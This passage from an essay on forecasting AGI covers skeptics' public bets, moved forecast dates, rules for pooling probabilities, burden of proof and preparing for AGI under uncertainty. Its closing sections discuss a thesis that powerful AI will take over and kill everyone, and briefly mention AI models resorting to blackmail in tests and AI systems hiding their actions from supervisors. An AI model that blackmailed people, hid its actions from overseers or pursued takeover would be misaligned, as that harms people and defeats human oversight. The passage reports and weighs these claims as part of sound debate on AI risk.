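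Reciprocal scoring suits a panel better than a lone dissenter. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Landgrebe and Smith believe the true figure is zero, but if they had to predict the panel's median, they should answer about 80%. The method can't reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares, which is what the dissenter thinks he has found, so indicators would be more useful to him.

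### Skeptics who have committed themselves

Few skeptics have made as many public forecasts as Gary Marcus. He doubts the methods and dates that others propose for AGI, but he does not say that it will never happen. In *Review of past predictions*, he lists long-standing weaknesses of language models and says that AI will presumably solve all of them "someday".

When Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He listed five tasks that AI "will not be able to" do in 2029, including following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description (The Next Web, 2022). Fortune (2022) reported that the stake was $500,000 and that a machine would have to do three of the five to count as AGI. Musk did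 not take the bet.

Marcus's bet with Brundage, on whether AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, is still open. If money were all that mattered, Brundage should have accepted the odds only if he was at least 91% sure of winning, while Marcus needed to be only 9% sure. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's own confidence from these odds. They left out physical tasks such as cooking, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The terms allow modest tailoring of a system to each task, using perhaps $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

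The judges have broad discretion and may need it for the task that requires a Nobel-calibre discovery "with little or no human involvement". A mathematician worked with the machine on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced. If the proof holds up, the judges will have to decide how much the mathematician contributed.

In January 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to the site's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of his proposed achievements before 2030, which suggests they expected him to lose the bet he had offered Musk. The forecasts are compatible because the later bet, with Brundage, had harder tasks and an earlier deadline.

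In April 2024, Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus replied in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, offering a much larger bet than the one he would make with Brundage that December. Under the terms in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus and his partner could win by finding one piece of intellectual work that the very best humans could do and AI could not. That is a fair reading of Musk's words, but a machine could fail this test and still be an AGI by most other standards.

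Marcus also made 25 predictions for 2025, sorted into high, medium and low confidence. Grading himself in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct, or 94%. He didn't give probabilities for these labels, so nobody can tell how well calibrated he was. He was well calibrated if "high confidence" meant 95%, but underconfident if it meant 80%.

Some of those predictions could hardly fail, such as that generative AI would continue to hallucinate. He took more of a risk in predicting that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet by the end of 2025. For 2026, he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of a bubble, but added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so rising valuations can't count against him. To his credit, he also predicted that his forecasts would do worse than the previous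 year's.

Bets on the AI business are easier to settle, because company accounts supply the numbers. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) agreed on numerical criteria for a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt receives $25,000 if the market crashes and pays $5,000 if it doesn't, so he breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is one in six. One commenter noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion in January 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026, and Marcus has asked for his money early. The result of the bet won't show whether AGI is possible or coming.

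Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum went further than Marcus. One, from April 2025, predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would not exist and would still not be imminent. The other, from October 2025, put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. Neither deadline has passed. A commenter on the second post objected that in 2018 its writer would have called the next seven years of progress extremely unlikely too.

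The writer of the second post added that his confidence in this was upwards of 95%. If he means that he is 95% sure the chance is as low as 0.1%, he should also allow for the other 5%. Suppose that in those cases the chance of AGI is 20%. His overall credence is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

which is eleven times what he stated. Anyone who offers a tiny probability on the strength of an argument should do this sum, because most of the probability may come from the cases in which the argument is wrong.

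The 2030 post named the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 as an indicator. Most models then scored close to zero on it. The post said that a much higher score within a few years would show incremental progress towards AGI, and that low scores would show slow progress or none. Astra's 62.7% on the next version of the test suggests that this kind of ability has improved quickly. But the post also said that even a perfect score would not show that a system is AGI, so its forecast for 2030 still stands.

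Freddie deBoer's rule is to ignore predictions about AI and consider only what people can show him now. The rule protects him from hype, but following it produces no forecast that could fail. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he therefore proposed a bet on the next three years, remarking that nobody takes skepticism seriously otherwise. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made testable forecasts more systematically. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews dated forecasts he made eight years earlier and has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed.

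LeCun and François Chollet, who designed the first ARC test, make route claims. LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because text teaches them too little about the physical world. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table when somebody pushes it. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly, but he had not said how many failed examples would make him give up the general claim, which is still unsettled.

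Chollet argued that making language models larger would not by itself enable them to handle new problems, and he designed ARC to measure that ability. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on the first version, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. GPT-4.5, a very large model without such reasoning, later scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-2, which is consistent with his claim about size. But o3's score refuted a broader reading of his claim, that systems built around language models would remain unable to handle new problems. Chollet thinks AGI is possible and has founded a company to pursue it by a different method.

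### When believers move the date

Believers in AGI face the charge that they are never wrong because they replace each missed date with a later one. Larson comes close to making this charge in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, where he recommends the book to anyone who wonders why AI is "always ten or twenty years away". But he objects mainly to the belief that AGI is "inevitable, and only a matter of time". According to The New Atlantis' review *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, he calls its eventual arrival a "scientific unknown", and he told Farsight that he doesn't consider it impossible.

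Marcus made the charge more directly in a talk that R&D World reported, saying he had heard for a quarter of a century that researchers would solve the problem "next year with a little bit more data". *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* accuses believers of pushing back their predicted dates. One of its examples is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario whose date had slipped to 2028 and then to 2029.

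AGI can seem to be always twenty years away without anyone having moved a date, because different people make the forecasts. Herbert Simon wrongly expected machines to do any human work within twenty years, and decades later Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Brooks compares belief in Kurzweil's 2029 to faith in a day of salvation, but Kurzweil has kept to that date for more than twenty years. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a strict conversation test by 2029, so people will be able to tell if he is wrong.

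A forecaster who moves a date may also be doing what the evidence requires. In August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a "weakly general" AI, which has to do less than the site's "first general AI system", was April 2027, 20 months away. Eleven months later, the median for the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 3 September 2027 according to one record and 23 August 2028 according to another, so the forecast date had become later by about 5 months or about 16.

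Some of that movement should happen without any news. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every month and the median is 20 months away. If eleven months pass and nothing arrives, the median is still 20 months away, so the date should have moved to about March 2028. A smaller move, to September 2027, would suggest that forecasters saw encouraging progress or had expected the chance to rise with time. A larger move, to August 2028, would mean that they had become somewhat more pessimistic. Either could be an honest update. Metaculus keeps the earlier forecasts and includes them in the scores, so forecasters who gave an early date a high probability will score worse if they were wrong.

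The same calculation shows when to stop trusting a forecaster. Someone who gives a technology an even chance of arriving within 20 months, and repeats this every 20 months, may have a sound reason for each new date. But by his own estimates, the probability of five misses in a row was 1 in 32. If he never mentions the earlier misses, or never says what result would make him expect a longer wait, he is evading refutation. It is a good sign if new evidence sometimes moves his date earlier as well as later.

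Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that one of the scenario's creators announced the delay. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the creators publish quarterly updates and define what they are forecasting as an AI that can do an AI company's coding in place of its staff. They revise their forecast publicly, but someone who relied on their first date was still misled.

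Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reacted differently to a missed forecast, keeping the date but narrowing the claim. In March 2025, he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. When the time was up, he said this was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Later, under questioning, he said it was true on many teams but not everywhere. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. By September 2026, only one of the five forecasts it had settled had come true, but it covers the most prominent predictions, so these aren't a representative sample of believers' forecasts.

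The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own forecasts. According to Lee, its latest edition counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and a forecast with several conditions had to meet all of them to count as correct. The same edition predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Marcus has predicted no AGI in 2027, also without a definition, so at the end of that year both could claim to be right.

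## Weighing a confident denier and deciding what to do

A reader who has forecasts from several people usually needs to combine them into a single probability to act on. Forecasters call this pooling. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date, and the reader gives her forecast a weight of 0.7 and a denier's forecast a weight of 0.3. How far the denier lowers the combined probability depends on which of two common rules the reader uses. Under one of them, a denier who puts the chance at exactly zero makes the combined probability zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

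### How a zero becomes a veto

The simpler rule multiplies each probability by the person's weight and adds the results. If the denier says 0.1%, the pooled probability is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 28.03%

If he says zero, it is 28%, so under this rule it hardly matters whether he thinks AGI is impossible or only extremely unlikely.

The other rule averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 40% means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. The reader takes the logarithm of each person's odds, averages the logarithms by weight and converts the result back. Raising each person's odds to the power of their weight and multiplying gives the same answer. A denier who says 0.1% has odds of about 0.001, so the pooled odds are

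0.667^0.7 × 0.001^0.3 ≈ 0.753 × 0.126 ≈ 0.095

which is a probability of 8.7%.

| The denier says | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.1% | 28.0% | 8.7% |
| 0.0001% | 28.0% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 28.0% | 0 |

The last row would be the same if the denier's weight were 0.01, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and considers it an advantage for a group whose members must each be able to block an outcome they detest. It is a fault in a forecast, because being certain that AGI won't come does not prevent it.

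Someone who calls AGI inevitable, and means 100%, has the same power in the other direction. If a group contains one person at 0% and one at 100%, the formula divides zero by zero, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts made by language models, returns 50% in such cases. This is only a convention to keep the program running, and neither person believes the 50%.

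### Which rule suits a denier

Averaging log-odds has a good record on ordinary forecasting questions. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared several ways of combining forecasts that 1,300 people had made on 69 geopolitical questions, and averaging log-odds beat both averaging probabilities and taking the median. On 847 settled questions from Metaculus, it also did slightly better than averaging probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.122 (lower is better). But the Metaculus forecasts all lay between 1% and 99%, so the comparison can't show how to handle a forecast of zero. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), however, pooled repeated forecasts by an AI system and found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities.

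Each rule also has a logical defect. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. They could be "AGI this century", "AGI later" and "AGI never". Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log-odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. A commenter suggested scaling the figures so that they total 100%, but then the probability of AGI this century depends on whether anyone also asked about the other two events.

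When new evidence arrives, averaging probabilities gives a result that depends on whether the reader averages before or after updating. Suppose the evidence is five times as likely if AGI is coming as if it isn't. The forecaster goes from 40% to 77% and the denier from 0.1% to 0.5%, which average to 54%. If the reader instead averages first and then updates the resulting 28%, she gets 66%. Averaging log-odds gives 32% in either order. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can avoid both defects. It also cites critics who think this matters little, because a pooled forecast isn't anybody's belief and needn't update like one.

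The 54% figure is lower than the 66% figure because it keeps the weight on the forecaster's view at 0.7. The evidence was 2.6 times as probable on her view as on the denier's, so the reader should now trust her more. If the reader raises that weight to 0.86, both routes give 66%.

Treating the weights this way suits an argument that AGI is impossible, because the argument is either sound or not and the reader doesn't know which. If she thinks it has a 30% chance of being sound, and would otherwise give AGI 40%, her probability is 0.7 × 40%, or 28%. The denier's weight is the probability that he is right, so his estimate of zero lowers hers without forcing it to zero. Averaging log-odds better suits people who have weighed much the same evidence and disagree somewhat about its strength.

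Averaging probabilities is also safer when a mistake could do serious harm. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a trillion, averaging their log-odds with equal weights gives one in a million, and a driver might cross. Averaging their probabilities gives 25%, so a driver who can't tell which engineer is competent should stay off the bridge.

But an overconfident believer can easily raise an average of probabilities. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the average is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Likewise, nearly all of the 28% in the AGI example comes from the forecaster. If she should have said 4%, the pooled figure should be 2.8%, so the reader has to examine her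 reasons as carefully as the denier's.

### What should change a denier's weight

If the denier relies on an argument, how much weight he gets should depend mostly on whether that argument has survived criticism from people who understand it. The Ingenia theorem has done poorly, because its proof would also rule out things that machines already do. Landgrebe and Smith's argument has done better, since they have a strong answer to proposals to copy a brain particle by particle. But they haven't shown that a machine needs a model of the human system to match what people do, so a weight of 0.3 seems generous. With a weight of 0.1, the pooled probability would be 36%.

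The next thing to ask for is a record of dated forecasts, since a denier who is usually right about what machines will fail to do next year probably understands something about them. The record must be the denier's own. Marcus has made many successful forecasts about the weaknesses of language models, but he expects researchers to eventually overcome them, so his successes lend little support to people who say "never".

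Skeptics can also set out their reasoning step by step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, define their target as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They list the steps that would have to happen first, give each a probability and multiply. Readers can challenge any step, and anyone can check the forecast in 2043. But small errors in the probabilities can change the result a lot. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, while ten steps at 80% each give 11%. The result is also too low if the forecaster overlooks a way around a step or doesn't account for success at one step making the next more likely.

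Someone who has said what would change his mind deserves more weight than someone who hasn't, provided the event he names could happen before AGI does. Someone who says "I'll believe it when I see it" is naming only AGI itself, which doesn't help anyone who has to plan for it.

Independence matters when several skeptics agree. Suppose four deniers give a probability of zero and one forecaster gives 40%. If all five get equal weight, the average is 8%. But if the four are repeating one argument from the same book, they should count as one person, and the average is 20%.

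Agreement between independent people can justify a conclusion more extreme than any of them reached. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start at 50%, collect separate evidence and arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim. Their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, which justifies an estimate of 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%. So the reader needs to know the experts' starting estimates and whether they used the same evidence, as well as their final estimates.

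Some forecasters allow for this by extremizing, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1 to push the pooled forecast away from 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites tournament studies in which extremizing improved scores. With a multiplier of 2, the 8.7% in the table becomes 0.9%. Extremizing would be a mistake if the forecaster and the denier had mostly read the same articles.

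### Holding laboratory leaders to the same list

Executives of AI companies earn money when people believe that AGI is near. This makes their claims less informative, though not necessarily false. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is close if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of the announcement is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so hearing it should raise a reader's credence that AGI is close from 40% to only 43%.

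Those executives also see systems before release, so they know things that outsiders don't. That is a reason to ask them for evidence that others can test, and some have offered more than others. Huang's September announcement gave neither a definition nor a forecast that could fail. Hassabis has named 2028 or 2029 and listed abilities that machines still lack, so people can check whether those gaps close. His statement deserves more weight than Huang's, though both men have a commercial interest. To his credit, Amodei made a prediction about AI writing 90% of code that was precise enough to grade. But he missed it and then narrowed it, so his next short deadline should get less weight.

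Agreement among these people is weaker evidence than it seems. The laboratories buy Nvidia's chips, compete for the same investors and watch the same test results, so the opinions of five optimistic chief executives are not independent. Skeptics may have interests too. A professor who has put "AI will never" in the title of a book would damage his reputation by changing his mind. In either case, a statement that goes against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it.

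### Who has to prove what

Deniers often say that believers carry the burden of proof. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and a machine that could do nearly all human intellectual work would be extraordinary. Believers can answer that "never" is an extraordinary claim too, since it covers every machine anyone will ever build. Calling a claim extraordinary amounts to giving it a low starting probability, and each side can use that probability to work out how strong its evidence has to be.

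Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, takes the objection seriously and admits that it was his own first reaction. He is discussing AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He suggests that people who find a claim too wild usually have in mind a simple way of looking at things that makes it improbable. For example, someone who says his startup will be the next Google is one of perhaps millions of founders, nearly all of whom fail. His claim therefore starts with a low probability, and he has to show what makes his company different.

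Karnofsky tries several such starting points on his own claims, including his claim that there is a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries to choose from, so the starting probability is at most one in 1,000. He argues that one in 1,000 is fair for the present century because technology has grown so fast lately, but concedes that this is still lower than his estimate by a factor of about 100.

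He uses Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2100 for the arrival date. Karnofsky himself puts the chance at about two-thirds. Going from 20% to two-thirds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, which is modest.

Karnofsky also considers the objection that AI of this kind might multiply the world economy's growth rate, which has been a few per cent a year for two centuries. He replies that growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run of history, but the steady recent record makes him doubt forecasts of 2036 or earlier. He answers the complaint that people have always overhyped AI by saying that most of the hype about human-level AI came between 1956 and 1973.

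Karnofsky's starting points are open to challenge. He was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which produced Davidson's report and the analyses of economic growth and past hype that he uses. He discloses this, but these reports are less independent of him, and of one another, than outside work would be. A skeptic can also choose a different comparison, such as grand scientific projects that never succeeded, and start much lower.

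A confident denier also needs strong evidence. With Davidson's central assumptions and a 10% probability of "never" in 1956, 70 years without AGI raise that probability to about 12%. To reach 99%, a denier needs evidence that is about 730 times as likely if AGI will never happen as if it will. A sound proof that AGI is impossible could be that strong, but a few well-chosen examples of machines making mistakes could not, because they would be almost as likely if AGI were thirty years away.

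Karnofsky argues that some people will presumably live through the most important century, and that they would fail to recognize it if they rejected every claim that sounds wild. Rejecting every claim of impossibility would also be a mistake, because people would keep funding perpetual motion machines.

### Waiting for an agreed warning

Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that experts won't agree AGI is close before it arrives. If he is right, a planner who ignores the dispute until they agree will still be ignoring it when AGI arrives. Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reported it. A student sitting with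 two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky thinks the students in groups were afraid of looking foolish. In his view, a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. Its value as evidence of a fire matters less. He expects no such signal for AGI, because people will always be able to explain away the latest achievement. Sometimes they will be right to, as with Deep Blue's victory at chess.

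Katja Grace (2021) disputes the psychology, citing a later version of the smoke experiment in which people in groups stayed put even with a fire alarm ringing. She thinks groups respond to danger as evidence builds, discussion grows and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. On her account, opinion about AGI could improve a good deal without a single decisive event.

The events of September 2026 fit Yudkowsky's prediction fairly well, since researchers went on disagreeing after Astra's test scores and the announcements by Huang and Brockman. They also fit Grace's account, because the discussion was much wider than ten years earlier. Neither account makes AGI more probable, because there would also be no agreed warning if AGI were impossible. But on both accounts, "most experts don't think it's close" would probably be true until shortly before AGI arrived, so it is weak evidence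 for "never".

### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

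Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who have to act. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that it is the right one, which also requires judging when to stop checking. Jeffrey's division of labour is still sensible for forecasts of AGI, because otherwise the danger can be counted twice, once when a forecaster raises her probability because AGI would be dangerous and again when a minister decides what to do.

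Suppose a ministry can spend 1 (say, £1 billion) to prepare schools and workers for AGI. If AGI arrives during the years that the preparation covers, the country will lose 200, and the preparation would prevent a tenth of that, or 20. With p for the probability of arrival in those years, preparing pays on average if

20p > 1, so p > 5%

In general, the threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent.

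A skeptic who is 90% sure that AGI won't come in that period gives it a 10% chance. The ministry's expected saving is then 2 for a cost of 1, so he should support the spending. A skeptic who is 99% sure gives it a 1% chance, which makes the expected saving 0.2, so he should oppose the spending. Both would call themselves very confident, yet the first should make the same choice as someone who thinks AGI is more likely than not.

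The choice of pooling rule can also determine whether the ministry prepares. If the denier says 0.1%, both rules give a pooled probability above 5%. If he says 0.0001%, averaging probabilities still gives 28%, but averaging log-odds gives 1.2%, so the ministry would do nothing. If he says zero, averaging log-odds gives zero, and the ministry would not prepare however large the loss might be.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argue that people should start preparing immediately because there is a non-zero chance of superintelligence coming early. The example shows that a non-zero chance isn't enough to justify preparing, since at 1% the ministry would waste its money. They compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning, but an extinguisher is worth buying early because it is cheap and works.

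The ministry also has to use the probability that AGI will cause the loss while its preparations are still useful. A skeptic may give AGI a 10% chance of ever arriving but only a 3% chance of arriving in the next twenty years, which is too low to justify paying for preparations that would be out of date after that. If he thinks AGI would have only a one-in-four chance of causing the loss, a 10% chance of AGI means a 2.5% chance of the loss, which is also too low.

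Waiting can be the best choice if useful information is coming. Suppose the denier's 5% for AGI by 2040 is exactly at the threshold for preparing, and would rise to 15% after a pass on a test of new tasks by 2029 or fall to 3% without one. He should prepare only after a pass, so waiting for the result makes sense if preparation started in 2029 would still work. Yudkowsky objects to people who say "later" without naming an event that would make them start or checking how long the work takes.

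### When a huge imagined loss decides everything

The calculation is easy to abuse. Raising the loss from 200 to 200 million drops the threshold from 5% to 0.000005%, so even a skeptic who is 99.9999% sure has to prepare. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

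The ministry's original sum is very different because it uses probabilities of 5% or 10%, and people buy insurance against much less likely events, such as their house burning down. The estimates of the loss and of how much preparation would help need evidence, just as the probability does. For the loss, this could include what earlier collapses in employment cost. New school courses might prevent a tenth of the damage from lost jobs, but there is no reason to think they would prevent a tenth of the damage from human extinction.

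One can also imagine very large losses from preparing, such as delaying a cure for all disease or giving one government permanent control of the technology. Nobody has shown that the possible losses on each side cancel out. A practical rule is to calculate first with the losses for which there is some evidence, and to be suspicious if the decision changes only when somebody adds a loss that nobody can estimate. Following this rule would sometimes mean ignoring a real danger that has no precedent, but philosophers haven't agreed on a better one.

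### When preparation fails or does harm

Preparing may be useless if nobody knows what AGI will look like. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared early work on AGI safety to trying to design airbags before anybody had thought of cars. If this objection is right, the share of the loss that preparation prevents should be lower in the formula. If that share is a fiftieth instead of a tenth, the threshold rises from 5% to 25%, and the skeptic who is 90% sure should vote against preparing.

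They answer that researchers have already published much useful safety work, and that AI systems already exist, whereas cars in the comparison did not. This answer is reasonable for work that researchers can test on present systems, but less convincing for detailed plans about machines nobody has designed.

Preparation can also do damage. A rule meant to control AGI may delay useful medical software, or protect large companies from smaller rivals. If such side effects cost the country another 3, the full cost is 4 and the threshold is 20%. So the calculation supports measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or worth having anyway, rather than caution in general. One example is training that helps workers change jobs for any reason.

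### Can anyone test a prediction of catastrophe?

Critics of AI safety say that predictions of disaster are unfalsifiable, the same complaint that others make about the claim that AGI will never happen. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will end up with alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and no testable ones about earlier systems. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, as laboratory leaders do.

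The book's title is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence and people were still alive long afterwards. That refutation would be good news, which a refutation of "AGI will never exist" need not be. The more serious complaint is that if the prediction is true, the proof will come too late to help anybody.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer earlier evidence, including AI models that resorted to blackmail in tests and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are recognisably human ways to behave badly and therefore support the opposite theory. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory does make predictions about present systems, and some of them have failed. Barnett and colleagues therefore can't fully maintain both that the evidence contradicts the theory and that no evidence could. They make a better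 point about Yudkowsky and Soares's conduct, saying that the two did not foresee how easily developers could make language models act friendly, and afterwards maintained that their theory had allowed for it all along.

Some defenders of the pessimists' theory reply that whether a prediction can be tested depends on the rival view. Pessimists and people who thought AGI was impossible expected different things, so events could favour one view over the other. But pessimists and optimists who both expected powerful AI agents may predict nearly the same events until very late, in which case the optimists' theory is equally untested. Critics respond that a theory that allows the sky to be either green or not green is untestable whatever its rivals predict. Both sides are partly right. A pessimist's theory has passed no test if it fits every way that AI systems might behave before the end, but good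 behaviour by weak systems doesn't settle what strong ones will do.

Yudkowsky asked AGI skeptics what they were confident machines would not do within two years. People can likewise ask him what behaviour his theory rules out in systems weaker than a superintelligence. He might fairly answer that we can predict a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting any of the moves. But we can base that prediction on the champion's long record of beating beginners, and we have no such record for a superintelligence.

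An untested prediction may still be true, so a decision-maker has to assign it some probability above zero. She can look at narrower, testable claims, such as whether AI systems hide what they are doing from the people who supervise them, and whether this becomes more or less common as the systems improve. Her decision may not even depend on the prediction. For example, a ministry that prepares for AGI because many people might lose their jobs would make the same calculation whether or not Yudkowsky and Soares are right.
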